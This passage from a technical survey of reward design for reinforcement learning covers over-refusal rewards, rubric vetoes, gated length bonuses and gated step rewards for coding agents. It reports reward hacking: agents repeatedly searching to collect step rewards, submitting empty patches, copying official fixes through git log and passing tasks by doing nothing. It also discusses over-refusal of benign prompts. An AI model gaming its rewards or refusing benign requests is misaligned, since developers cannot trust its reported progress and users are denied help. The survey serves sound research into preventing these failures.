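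Removing the gate doesn't solve the problem. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) tested a reward that, on harmful prompts, added a score for the model's reasoning to a score for the safety of its answer. Answer safety soon stopped improving, but the reasoning score kept driving training and made over-refusal worse on benign prompts. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) used a weighted sum with a penalty for over-refusal. When the penalty had about the same weight as safety, the model swung between refusing too much and complying with unsafe requests.

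Several recent methods use different rewards for harmful and benign prompts:

- *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) rewards refusals of malicious requests but judges responses to benign prompts on helpfulness, so refusing everything does not pay.
- *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) applies a minimum operator to the scores on benign prompts, which prevents a high safety score from making up for a useless answer.
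- *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) gives up to 0.5 for safety on sensitive prompts and another 1.0 for complying. An unnecessary refusal therefore earns at most a third of the available reward.

Like Llama 2's tags, these methods use the type of prompt to choose the reward, but they add a direct incentive to answer benign prompts. They still depend on classifying the prompts correctly.

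### Are the two designs still in use?

OpenAI still uses the safe-completions approach. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has a section called "Safe Completions" and uses the safe completion rate as the main measure in its tests with challenging prompts. The card also compares safe handling of harmful requests with helpfulness on legitimate ones, and reports that Astra improves on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 on both. The name and the measure do not establish that training still multiplies the safety and helpfulness scores.

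The 2023 paper documents Meta's use of the piecewise rule in Llama 2-Chat, but this is weak evidence of how Meta trains its current models.

### Veto criteria in rubric rewards

A *rubric* lists separate criteria for judging a response, often written for one particular prompt. A language model checks each criterion, and the simplest reward is the fraction of criteria that the response meets. Under this additive reward, a response can make up for a serious failure by meeting more minor criteria. Several designs from 2026 therefore include a *veto*, a strict gate that removes the reward if the response fails a critical criterion.

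Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, add vetoes during training in response to reward hacking. At each step, a judge compares the highest-scoring response with a reference answer from GPT-4.1. If the response has exploited a loophole, the judge either rewrites the criterion or adds a new one that forbids the trick. The reward is then

r_veto = (share of criteria satisfied) × s₁·s₂·…·s_n

where each s is 1 if the response obeys one of the added rules and 0 if it breaks it. A response that satisfies nine of ten criteria but breaks one of these rules earns 0 instead of 0.9.

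Other designs apply the veto to different parts of the reward. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), a confirmed pitfall cancels the credit for both the final answer and the rubric. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) divides the rubric into dimensions, each with a clause that cancels that dimension's credit for failures such as delaying urgent medical care. The dimension scores are still added together, so a strong score on one can offset a veto on another.

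*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the criteria for image-based questions into essential and additional ones. A response earns no reward if it fails one essential criterion or only partly satisfies two. However, the method first rescales the scores within each group of responses, so whether a response earns any reward can depend on the others in its group. If every response passes an essential criterion, only the best keeps a full score and the others count as partly satisfying it. By this formula, a response with nearly perfect scores on two essential criteria earns no reward if other responses do slightly better on both.

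Their method scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher on average across 15 benchmarks than training on answer correctness alone. But it also changed several other parts of the reward, so the gain can't be credited to the veto.

Vetoes make grading errors more serious. If a judge wrongly reports a violation 2% of the time on each of five independent veto criteria, nearly 10% of acceptable responses earn nothing. Yu and colleagues trained a grader that was right on 95.0% of individual criteria but graded every criterion correctly on only 87.3% of responses. It also had an 18.0% false-positive rate on responses written to fool it, so a veto that relied on it could miss the responses that are most important to stop.

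A veto also removes the partial credit that helps a weak policy improve. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) keeps that credit by rewarding the share of required criteria satisfied, with optional bonuses and penalties but no veto.

Fixed penalties for failing a gate also need care. *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training safer agents, gives −0.5 to any rollout that runs out of tokens before finishing. A finished rollout earns its rubric score but loses 0.6 if it omits its reasoning. A finished rollout that omits its reasoning and has a rubric score below 0.1 therefore earns less than an unfinished one.

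## Correct answers as a condition for brevity in mathematics models

Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before they answer, so developers train them to be brief as well as correct. Correctness is harder to achieve than brevity, so a gate that rewards brevity only when the answer is correct makes the easier goal depend on the harder one. The GDPO paper, by Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA, tests such a gate in the most detail, comparing it with additive rewards at several weights.

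### Training for right answers within 4,000 tokens

Liu and colleagues trained three models for 500 steps on a set of 40,000 competition-level problems, with 16 rollouts per problem and at most 8,000 tokens per rollout. The reward had two terms, each worth 1 or 0. One rewarded a correct final answer, and the other rewarded a response of at most 4,000 tokens. They trained each model once with GRPO and once with GDPO, which normalizes the two terms separately.

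With the smallest model, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, both methods reached nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. Correctness then recovered, more so under GDPO. After about 400 steps, GRPO's correctness began to fall again and its longest responses grew sharply, even though the average length reward stayed near its maximum. Under GDPO, correctness kept rising and the longest responses kept getting shorter.

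The tests allowed 32,000 tokens and counted a right answer of any length. On AIME, a mathematics competition, the results were as follows, with the share of responses over 4,000 tokens in brackets:

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

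Nearly all responses now met the limit, but every model lost accuracy on AIME. On the other four benchmarks, accuracy changed little or rose. GDPO did better than GRPO on AIME with all three models, but GRPO was slightly ahead on two other benchmarks with each of the two larger models. The paper's claim that GDPO "consistently outperforms" GRPO is therefore too strong.

### Why lower weights changed little

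One remedy is to give the length term less weight. Liu and colleagues tried weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 on DeepSeek-R1-7B, keeping the weight on correctness at 1. With GRPO, halving the length weight barely changed the share of over-length answers on AIME, from 2.1% to 2.3%. The share rose noticeably only at a weight of 0.25, to 4.9%.

A calculation with average rewards suggests why. Suppose the model solves a problem with probability p_S if it keeps to the limit and p_L if it goes over. With a length weight of w, the additive reward averages

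short answer = p_S + w

long answer = p_L

A long answer is better only if p_L − p_S exceeds w. Even at w = 0.25, the extra length must raise the chance of success by more than 25 percentage points. If few problems gain that much from a longer answer, nearly the same policy is optimal under all four weights.

GRPO also cancels the weight in groups where every answer is wrong, but that can't be the whole explanation. GDPO does not cancel it, and its share of over-length answers rose only from 0.2% to 0.8% when the weight was halved.

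### Paying for brevity only when the answer is right

Liu and colleagues then replaced the length term with a *conditioned length reward*, a strict gate that gives 1 if the response is within the limit and the answer is correct, and 0 otherwise. With this term weighted at 1, a short correct answer receives a total reward of 2, a long correct answer receives 1, and a wrong answer receives 0. Under the earlier additive reward, a short wrong answer received 1, the same as a long correct one.

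The average reward for a short answer is now p_S·(1 + w), so a long answer is the better choice if

p_L / p_S > 1 + w

With the gated reward, the choice between a short and a long answer depends on the ratio of their chances of being correct instead of the difference, which matters most on hard problems. Suppose a short answer is correct 10% of the time and a long one 25%. At w = 1, the additive reward favours the short answer by 1.10 to 0.25, but the gated reward favours the long one by 0.25 to 0.20. On an easy problem, where the chances are 90% and 95%, both rewards favour the short answer, so the gate relaxes the length limit mainly where extra reasoning helps most.

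The results for DeepSeek-R1-7B at a weight of 1 fit this pattern. Brackets again show the share of over-length answers.

| Benchmark | Before training | GRPO, additive | GRPO, gated | GDPO, additive | GDPO, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.3% (29.2%) | 53.1% (0.2%) | 57.7% (12.3%) |
| AMC | 82.9% (57.2%) | 83.8% (0.6%) | 82.9% (8.6%) | 84.0% (0.3%) | 85.9% (3.8%) |
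| MATH | 93.6% (26.0%) | 94.1% (0.5%) | 93.2% (2.7%) | 93.9% (0.1%) | 93.9% (1.4%) |
| Minerva | 49.8% (41.8%) | 53.2% (0.2%) | 53.2% (2.5%) | 53.8% (0.1%) | 53.4% (1.0%) |
| Olympiad | 58.2% (60.6%) | 60.2% (1.1%) | 59.1% (10.3%) | 59.7% (0.4%) | 60.8% (6.2%) |

Over-length answers increased most on AIME and least on MATH and Minerva. With GRPO, the gate raised accuracy only on AIME and lowered it on AMC, MATH and Olympiad, so the average over the five benchmarks stayed at 68.3%. With GDPO, accuracy rose on three benchmarks, stayed the same on MATH and fell slightly on Minerva. The training curves also improved, as the model no longer maximized the length term so quickly and correctness dipped only slightly before recovering.

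### Gating compared with a lower weight

The full set of weights gives a less favourable picture of the gate under GRPO. These are the AIME results:

| Length weight | GRPO, additive | GRPO, gated | GDPO, additive | GDPO, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.3% (29.2%) | 53.1% (0.2%) | 57.7% (12.3%) |
| 0.75 | 51.2% (2.5%) | 55.5% (38.3%) | 54.4% (1.5%) | 56.0% (31.9%) |
| 0.5 | 52.1% (2.3%) | 56.5% (43.8%) | 53.8% (0.8%) | 57.7% (32.1%) |
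| 0.25 | 53.3% (4.9%) | 56.8% (51.2%) | 54.7% (3.9%) | 57.7% (32.8%) |

Additive GRPO with a weight of 0.25 was as accurate on AIME as gated GRPO with a weight of 1, and far fewer of its answers exceeded the limit. Its average accuracy across the five benchmarks was also slightly higher, at 68.8% against 68.3%. A designer using GRPO would have done better to lower the weight than to keep it at 1 and add the gate.

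The gate made the weight more useful. Under gated GRPO, each reduction in the weight raised both accuracy and the share of long answers, and accuracy reached levels that no additive run matched. However, Liu and colleagues did not try an additive weight below 0.25, where the weight was starting to have an effect. A weight of 0.1 might have closed some of the gap.

The gate was meant to produce more answers that were both right and short, but it is also unclear whether it did. Under additive GDPO at a weight of 1, at least 52.9% of AIME answers were right and short, because 53.1% were right and only 0.2% were too long. Under gated GDPO, the share could be anywhere from 45.4% to 57.7%, depending on how many of the over-length answers were right. An increase is certain only if fewer than about 37% of them were. For GRPO, an increase is certain only below about 11% and impossible above 18%. Before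 training, at least 48% of over-length answers were right. That percentage probably fell as long answers became confined to harder problems, but the gate still seems unlikely to have increased the share of right and short answers under GRPO.

GDPO's gain of 4.6 points on AIME amounts to fewer than two of the test's 30 problems. Liu and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each problem, which reduces the noise in a single model's score, but they report no repeated training runs for mathematics.

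### Why separate normalization helps

For two reward terms a and b, GDPO (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization) first gives each response in a group the advantage

Aᵢ = w_a·(aᵢ − mean(a)) / std(a) + w_b·(bᵢ − mean(b)) / std(b)

When Liu and colleagues left out the later batch step, which rescales these sums, some runs failed to converge.

They illustrate the difference from GRPO with two rollouts and two rewards worth 1 or 0. If one rollout earns a total of 0 and the other 1, GRPO gives them advantages of −1 and +1. Totals of 0 and 2 give the same result, so earning both rewards brings no larger update than earning one. GDPO gives −2 and +2 when the totals are 0 and 2. (The paper's figures are 0.71 and 1.41, because its standard deviation divides by G − 1.)

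The same calculation shows how GDPO and the gate interact. This table gives the advantage of the first response in each pair when both weights are 1, before the batch step:

| Pair | GRPO, additive | GDPO, additive | GRPO, gated | GDPO, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short right answer against long wrong one | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Short right answer against short wrong one | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Long right answer against short wrong one | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
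| Short wrong answer against long wrong one | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

GDPO alone doesn't favor a long correct answer over a short wrong one. The first earns only the correctness reward and the second only the length reward, so the normalized differences cancel. The same cancellation occurs in another of the paper's examples, where two of three rollouts earn one reward and the third earns the other. Liu and colleagues say that GDPO gives these rollouts nonzero advantages, but with equal weights, each rollout's normalized rewards sum to zero.

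The gate removes the incentive to write short wrong answers, and GDPO gives short right answers a larger advantage than long ones. In larger groups, GDPO puts more emphasis on whichever reward is rarer. Suppose half of 16 answers are right and only one of those is short. Under GDPO, the gap in advantage between the short right answer and a long one is about twice the gap between a long right answer and a wrong one. Under GRPO, the two gaps are equal.

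This extra emphasis on rare short solutions fits the lower share of over-length answers under gated GDPO, but it doesn't explain the higher accuracy. Liu and colleagues attribute the accuracy to more precise advantages and steadier training, but they report no experiment that separates the two. Their best-replicated evidence for GDPO is an average of five runs on a tool-calling task without this gate. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GDPO's accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 30.2% for GRPO. With a 3-billion-parameter model, it was 40.9%, compared with 39.2%.

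### Limits of the gate

Liu and colleagues write that conditioning the easy reward makes the model maximize the more important one first and will "completely alleviate" the problem. The gate removes the reward for short wrong answers, but at a weight of 1 a short right answer still gets twice the reward of a long one, so the model can still gain by giving up some accuracy. If it solves a problem 30% of the time with a short answer and 50% with a long one, the average rewards are 0.6 and 0.5, and training favours the short answer. Gated GRPO at that weight was still less accurate on AIME than the model before training.

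Liu and colleagues could not have compared strict and soft gates in the mathematics experiments, because correctness was always 0 or 1. They could have done so in the coding experiments, which rewarded the share of tests a program passed, but they used a strict gate in every coding run. A program that passed nine of ten tests earned 0.9 for correctness but no length bonus, because the gate required every test to pass. The results therefore don't show how a soft gate would have done. With correctness and gated length as the only rewards, GDPO's pass rates were 1.1 to 3.3 points higher than GRPO's.

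Some coding runs added an ungated reward for programs that run without errors, which even a program that does nothing could earn. Under GDPO, the extra reward reduced errors but lowered the pass rate on all four coding benchmarks, by 0.2 to 3.3 points. Under GRPO, the pass rate rose on three of the four, leaving the two methods with similar pass rates. The differences are small, but the GDPO result is what one might expect from an easy, ungated reward.

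### A gated bonus that keeps paying for shorter answers

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, tested a different gated bonus with GRPO and the small model Qwen3-1.7B. Apart from a separate format reward, a right answer of ℓ tokens earned

1 + 0.3·(1 − ℓ/L)

where L is the maximum length, so every token saved added a little more reward. In other runs, they also applied a length signal to wrong answers, with weights from 0.01 to 0.1. The table shows results on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, after 1,200 steps unless noted.

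| Reward | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88.8% | 5,553 |
| Correctness only, after 1,000 steps | 88.8% | 4,091 |
| Gated bonus, one run | 84.4% | 2,255 |
| Gated bonus, another run | 59.6% | 591 |
| Length signal on wrong answers, 0.01 | 65.8% | 901 |
| Length signal on wrong answers, 0.05 | 61.8% | 991 |
| Length signal on wrong answers, 0.1 | 66.2% | 1,453 |

All three runs with a length signal on wrong answers collapsed, which fits the earlier finding that GRPO magnifies even a small leak. But one of the two gated runs also collapsed, and with only one run at each weight, this is weak evidence that the leak was responsible. The paper's text also describes the signal as a penalty for long wrong answers, which would amount to a leaky gate, but its printed formula penalizes short ones.

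The gated run that held up on MATH-500 lost accuracy on harder tests, falling from 55.3% to 33.2% on OlympiadBench and from 30.0% to 10.0% on AIME 2025. One possible cause is the easy problems in the training set. When all 16 answers to a problem are right, length alone determines their advantages, however small the bonus. The model may then also shorten its answers to problems that need longer reasoning.

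No advantage in a group of 16 can exceed √15, or about 3.9, so the advantages can't grow without limit as the lengths in the group become more alike, contrary to what Lee and colleagues argue. The danger is that the advantages don't shrink along with the differences in length, so training keeps pushing for brevity.

With a fixed limit of 4,000 tokens, the length reward stops favouring shorter answers once every answer to a problem is under the limit, because all correct answers then receive the same length reward. Lee and colleagues found that methods with such thresholds stayed stable. They attribute this to the reward's zero slope, but GRPO never uses the slope of the reward. A more likely explanation is that the reward stops favouring shorter answers once they are all under the limit.

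Their remedy, ACOER, keeps the strict gate but adjusts the bonus's weight during training. The weight starts at 0.02, grows by 2% per update while accuracy holds, and shrinks by 5% when accuracy drops by 2 percentage points or more. ACOER also measures length against a budget based on recent correct answers. It reached 88.4% on MATH-500 with an average of 2,134 tokens and kept its OlympiadBench accuracy at 55.3%. But on the hardest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels, accuracy fell from 78.4% to 74.6%.

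### GDPO in other researchers' work

Liu and colleagues published GDPO at ICML in 2026, and other researchers have adopted it. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses it to train a search agent. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) combines it with a curriculum that phases in a length penalty. Their use of GDPO is not evidence that it works better than GRPO.

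*Two is better than one* (2026) offers closer support. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model and different rewards, accuracy stayed at its peak when the rewards were normalized separately, but peaked early and then drifted down when they were summed before normalization. The paper attributes this to the higher-variance reward dominating a plain sum. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves more generally that GRPO treats reward combinations with the same total identically. Both results concern normalization, not the gate on length.

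Verma reports four failed runs of a method also called GDPO, but this was his own Group-Decomposed Policy Optimization, not NVIDIA's method. It too normalizes each reward separately. He used it to train a search agent with five reward terms: F1, grounding in the retrieved text, cost, redundancy and an action penalty. None of the runs beat his earlier design, which combined the terms into one gated reward:

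| Run | Variant | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | Five separate terms | Failed; best score not measured |
| G2 | Terms for search strategy | Unstable or crashed; best score not measured |
| G3 | Gated strategy terms | Ran out of memory at about step 213, with no learning |
| G4 | Budgeted marginal utility | No learning by about step 250 |

Verma blames correlation between the terms. An agent that searches well tends to ground its answers well but also to incur higher costs, so the separately normalized terms partly cancel. But correctness and brevity conflict in a similar way in Liu and colleagues' experiments, and GDPO worked despite this.

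Verma's other diagnosis, that the correctness signal became diluted, is more convincing. If five uncorrelated terms have equal weights, normalizing each one separately leaves correctness with only a fifth of the variance in their sum, however large its share was before. But the four runs included missing scores and a memory failure, so this explanation is plausible but untested. Verma advises gating the secondary terms on correctness first, then normalizing a secondary term only if its variance overwhelms the main reward.

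## Submitted work as a condition for step rewards in software agents

A software agent repairs a program over many turns. On each turn it issues a command, such as a search or an edit, and reads the output. When it finishes, it submits a *patch*, the set of changes it made to the code, and automated tests check whether the patch works. A small model almost never passes these tests, so a designer may add small step rewards for well-formed or successful commands, which even a weak model can earn. The agent could then collect these rewards without repairing anything. Sun and colleagues' method, Gated Reward Accumulation (G-RA), applies a strict gate that grants the step rewards only if the rollout as a whole reaches a minimum outcome.

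### Outcome levels, priorities and thresholds

The outcome reward has four levels:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| The agent runs out of turns without submitting | −2 |
| It submits without having changed any code | −1 |
| It submits a patch that fails the tests | 0 |
| It submits a patch that passes | 10 |

Each turn can also earn three step rewards:

- **Format:** 0.1 if the response has the required layout and the software can read the command.
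- **Execution:** 0.1 if the command runs without an error.
- **Choice of tool:** 0.2 for using the shell, the file editor or the submit tool, and 0.1 for a web search.

A turn is therefore worth up to 0.4, and a rollout of 15 turns, the limit in these experiments, up to 6.

Each reward term has a priority and counts only if all terms with higher priority reach their thresholds. The outcome has priority 3, format has priority 2, and the other two terms have priority 1. The thresholds for outcome and format are both 0. This creates two successive gates. A bad outcome cancels all the step rewards, and a badly formatted command cancels the other two rewards for that turn.

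The paper's formula and text disagree about whether a patch that fails the tests keeps its step rewards. Under the printed formula it would lose them, because step rewards are canceled when the outcome reward is at or below the threshold, and a failing patch scores 0, exactly at the threshold. Under the text's rule, they are canceled only when the agent submits nothing or an empty patch. Reading the formula as "below" would match the text on outcomes but not on format, because an unreadable command also scores exactly 0 and, under the text's rule, cancels the rest of that turn's rewards. The difference matters little for format, since an unreadable command can't run anyway, but it matters a lot for outcomes, because nearly every patch from this model fails.

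### Collapse under the additive reward

Sun and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to imitate about 3,000 rollouts by a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3, on 457 repair tasks taken from GitHub. They then trained it on the same tasks with GRPO for up to 100 steps. One version used the gate, and the other added all the rewards.

The main test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues checked by people. *Completion* is the share of rollouts in which the agent submits, *modification* the share in which it changes the code and then submits, and *resolution* the share of tasks solved. Subtracting modification from completion gives the share of empty submissions. The figures are averages over three random seeds.

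| Training | Completion | Modification | Empty submissions | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 47.6% | 19.6% | 28.0% | 0.2% |
| Additive, 25 steps | 19.4% | 6.6% | 12.8% | 0% |
| Additive, 50 steps | 12.4% | 4.6% | 7.8% | 0% |
| Additive, 75 steps | 9.0% | 4.0% | 5.0% | 0% |
| Additive, 100 steps | 1.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Gated, 25 steps | 67.0% | 23.8% | 43.2% | 0.2% |
| Gated, 50 steps | 79.0% | 22.2% | 56.8% | 0.2% |
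| Gated, 75 steps | 93.8% | 22.4% | 71.4% | 0.2% |
| Gated, 100 steps | 80.6% | 17.2% | 63.4% | 0.2% |

Under the additive reward, the total reward kept rising during training while the outcome reward fell. The agent repeatedly ran *grep*, a text search command, until it had no turns left. In one rollout, it spent at least nine turns searching for and viewing code, although the issue already named the relevant module. In another, on a Linux system, it tried to open a Windows file path from the issue's error message. Under the stated rules, even a failed attempt to open a file earns 0.3 because the format and choice of tool are correct.

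The size of the rewards explains why not submitting could earn more. If step rewards add up over the rollout, 15 successful searches without a submission earn 15 × 0.4 − 2 = 4. Submitting an empty patch on turn t earns 0.4t − 1, which is less than 4 before turn 13. Submitting a failing patch earns 0.4t, which is less than 4 before turn 10. An agent that tended to submit earlier than that would earn more by never submitting.

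An agent that made a useless edit, kept searching and submitted on the last turn would earn 6, which made this a better way to exploit the reward than endless searching. The agent had the information it needed to do this, because the instructions described a penalty for exceeding 15 turns and the tool output showed the current turn. But training made submission rarer, probably because submitting early gave up the step rewards for the remaining turns.

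Smaller step rewards might also have prevented the collapse. If each turn earned less than about 0.07, submitting an empty patch on the first turn would earn more than searching to the end. Sun and colleagues tested only one set of additive weights, so the experiment does not show that a gate was necessary. However, smaller weights would not help in groups where no rollout ends in a submission, because GRPO would magnify the differences in step rewards.

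### What the gated agent learned

The gate prevented the collapse, and completion nearly doubled by step 75, rising by 46.2 percentage points. Almost all of the increase came from empty submissions, since modification rose by only 2.8 points. The share of the agent's submissions that contained a code change fell from about 41% before this training to about 24% at step 75.

The paper's headline figures for SWE-bench Verified are 93.8% completion, from training step 75, and 23.8% modification, from step 25. By step 100, completion had dropped to 80.6% and modification was lower than before reinforcement learning. Sun and colleagues do not explain the drop. They had removed the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model because early runs were numerically unstable, so nothing in the objective kept the policy close to its earlier behaviour.

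The gated agent did better on a second test, which used 50 crashes in the Linux kernel. At step 75, completion had risen from 22% to 86% and modification from 12% to 42%. Many of the new submissions therefore contained changes, but none of them fixed a crash.

The resolution rate was 0.2%, or one task in 500, both before and after gated training. The experiment shows that the agent learned to submit, and on one benchmark to edit more often, but not that it became better at repairing software. Completion rate is a poor substitute for resolution rate, since Gemini 2.5 Pro submitted in only 19.6% of rollouts in the same environment but solved 3.6% of the tasks.

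Much of the gain in completion may have come from the outcome reward. Calling the submit tool raises this reward from −2 to at least −1, with or without step rewards. The four reward levels give partial credit, so a group can provide a learning signal even when no rollout solves the task.

### What the threshold sweep shows about delay

Sun and colleagues also trained the agent with four thresholds for the outcome. The next table shows total rewards under the text's version of the gate, assuming every turn earns the full 0.4.

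| Behaviour | Threshold −2 | Threshold −1 | Threshold 0 | Threshold 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for 15 turns, never submit | 4.0 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Submit an empty patch on turn 8 | 2.2 | 2.2 | −1 | −1 |
| Submit an empty patch on turn 15 | 5.0 | 5.0 | −1 | −1 |
| Submit a failing patch on turn 8 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0 |
| Submit a failing patch on turn 15 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0 |
| Solve the task on turn 8 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 |

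With a threshold of −2, the gate never closes, and completion and modification both fell to zero after 75 steps. This mostly repeats the additive result, since the two rewards are practically the same. But it helps to settle how the gate worked, because the collapse would be hard to explain under the printed formula, where a threshold of −2 would cancel the step rewards of an agent that never submits.

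With a threshold of 10, only solved tasks receive step rewards. Completion and modification still improved, but more slowly than with a threshold of −1, which allows step rewards after any submission. Sun and colleagues conclude that step rewards can be useful in long tasks. Because this agent almost never solved a task, the run with the strictest gate was close to training on the outcome reward alone. The improvement in that run supports the view that the outcome levels provided a good part of the signal.

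The sweep is this study's best evidence on the downside of withholding step rewards until a rollout passes a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces how often rollouts receive those rewards. The delay itself doesn't matter, because GRPO uses only a rollout's total reward, regardless of when the parts arrive. Going by the scores on SWE-bench Verified, 47.6% of rollouts at the start of reinforcement learning would have passed a threshold of −1, 19.6% a threshold of 0 and 0.2% a threshold of 10. If those rates held on every task, the chance that at least one rollout in a group of eight received its step rewards would be 99%, 83% and 1.6%, respectively.

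The sweep compares only completion and modification. None of the runs learned to solve tasks, so the sweep can't show whether a strict threshold slows that learning.

None of the first three thresholds removes the incentive to use up turns. At a threshold of −1, an agent earns more by searching for 14 turns and then submitting an empty patch than by submitting a failing patch on turn 8. At 0, it must make some edit first, but extra turns still increase its reward. The gate determines whether the step rewards count, but those rewards still encourage activity for its own sake.

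### Step rewards that do not pay for extra turns

One way to remove that incentive is to penalize bad commands instead of rewarding good ones. For a single response, the two differ only by a constant, but agents take different numbers of turns. If b of an agent's n commands have a bad format, a bonus of 0.1 for each good one adds up to

0.1·(n − b) = 0.1·n − 0.1·b

If an agent is rewarded for each valid tool call, its total reward grows with every such call, even a useless one. Penalizing only invalid calls avoids this. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes a design in which task completion determines the reward for the whole rollout and the tokens of invalid tool calls receive a separate penalty. Valid but pointless searches therefore add nothing to the reward.

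*SWE-MILE* (2026) rewards each step by the change in a potential, which rises when the agent opens relevant files for the first time and when more tests pass. Viewing the same file again adds nothing. An agent that breaks working code loses reward before it can earn any for the repair. In Sun and colleagues' environment, by contrast, the fifteenth search earned as much reward as the first.

The paper's claim that rewards based on potential differences naturally prevent reward hacking is too strong, because an agent can still earn the reward for opening relevant files without fixing anything. The method also limits large gains and large losses in test results unequally, so they no longer cancel exactly. But an agent earns the reward only the first time it opens each relevant file, which limits how much it can earn by opening files.

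An outcome gate also requires an outcome that the agent can't fake. Some GitHub-based environments contain later versions of the code, and an agent can use *git log* to copy the official fix. A gate would then release the step rewards for a copied solution. Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) disable both *git log* and *git show* in *SWE-Master*.

### Training on the final result without step rewards

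Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, avoided step rewards altogether. A patch that passes the tests earns 1 and any other outcome earns 0, minus a penalty for long rollouts. The penalty is zero up to turn 10 and then rises in a straight line to 1 at the turn limit T:

R = success − (n − 10)/(T − 10) for a rollout of n ≥ 10 turns

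Golubev and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which initially solved 11.4% of SWE-bench Verified. Its main weakness was badly formatted commands, the problem that Sun and colleagues' format reward addresses. To deal with this before reinforcement learning, Golubev and colleagues ran the model ten times on each task and trained it on its 6,548 successful rollouts, leaving out the turns with formatting errors. They then trained it in two stages of reinforcement learning.

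| Stage | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-rebench, May | SWE-rebench, June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 11.4% | 14.5% | 14.6% |
| After training on its own successes | 20.5% | 22.5% | 21.0% |
| After the first RL stage | 35.7% | 36.5% | 31.2% |
| After the second RL stage | 39.0% | 35.0% | 31.7% |

SWE-rebench is a collection of newer issues, and the training data included neither monthly set. Most of the improvement came in the first stage of reinforcement learning. The second stage added 3.3 points on SWE-bench Verified but made no clear difference on the newer issues.

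This agent learned from a single result at the end of dozens of turns, so step rewards are not essential. But the two experiments differ in too many ways for their results to show which reward is better:

| | Gated step rewards | Final result and length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 3 billion | 72 billion |
| Tasks for reinforcement learning | 457 | 7,249, then 2,028 |
| Turn limit | 15 | 40, then 80 |
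| Maximum context in tokens | 16,000 | 65,000, then 131,000 |
| GPUs | 4 | 128 |
| Solved before reinforcement learning | 0.2% | 20.5% |
| Solved afterwards | 0.2% | 39.0% |

The starting success rate is probably the most important difference. Before reinforcement learning, the 72-billion-parameter model solved 43.0% of the SWE-bench Verified problems at least once in ten attempts. On training tasks of similar difficulty, more than 40% of groups of ten attempts would contain a success. If the smaller model succeeded at its average rate on every task, only about 2% of its groups would contain one.

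The 15-turn limit may also have held the smaller model back. Song and colleagues collected rollouts from two strong models and found that most solved tasks took between 20 and 60 turns. DeepSeek-V3 solved 16.4% of SWE-bench Verified in Sun and colleagues' environment, so some tasks can be solved within 15 turns, but the limit probably excludes many solutions.

Golubev and colleagues' length penalty has no gate, so it also applies to failed rollouts. With a limit of 40 turns, a solution on turn 25 earns 0.5 and one on turn 40 earns 0, the same as a failure within 10 turns. An agent that could submit a failing patch on turn 10 gains from working 15 more turns only if this raises its chance of success by more than 50 percentage points. In the second stage, where the limit was 80, the required increase was about 21 points. Rollouts became longer in this stage, and the smaller penalty per turn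 and the harder tasks are both possible reasons.

The penalty also discourages the agent from repeating commands until the turns run out. Golubev and colleagues found that very long rollouts were often repetitive loops. Some developers discard rollouts that exceed the model's context limit, but the agent then can't learn from them that looping is bad, and loops can become more common. So an agent can get stuck in loops even when no step reward encourages them.

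Golubev and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses of rewarding only the final result. First, a single score for thousands of tokens gives little information about which actions helped. They suggest that intermediate rewards, such as credit for passing some of the tests, could help. Second, the reward encourages the agent to submit a patch "at any cost", even when it is unlikely to work. Sun and colleagues' outcome reward encourages this more strongly, because an agent that declines to submit receives the lowest score. A rise in completion to 93.8% is therefore not clearly desirable when 0.2% of the tasks are solved.

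### Gates against doing nothing

An agent can also sometimes earn partial credit without doing anything. *Anchor* cites an earlier finding that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, because the checker accepted empty responses.

*Anchor* applies its own checks to ERP-Bench, a set of 300 tasks in business software in which agents plan purchases, production and invoices. The checks produce three scores from 0 to 100: c for the share of constraints satisfied, o for how close the plan is to the best possible one, and h for record-keeping. The reward is

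R = 0 if a hard-zero gate applies

R = 0.25·c if any constraint fails

R = 0.25·c + 0.60·o + 0.15·h otherwise

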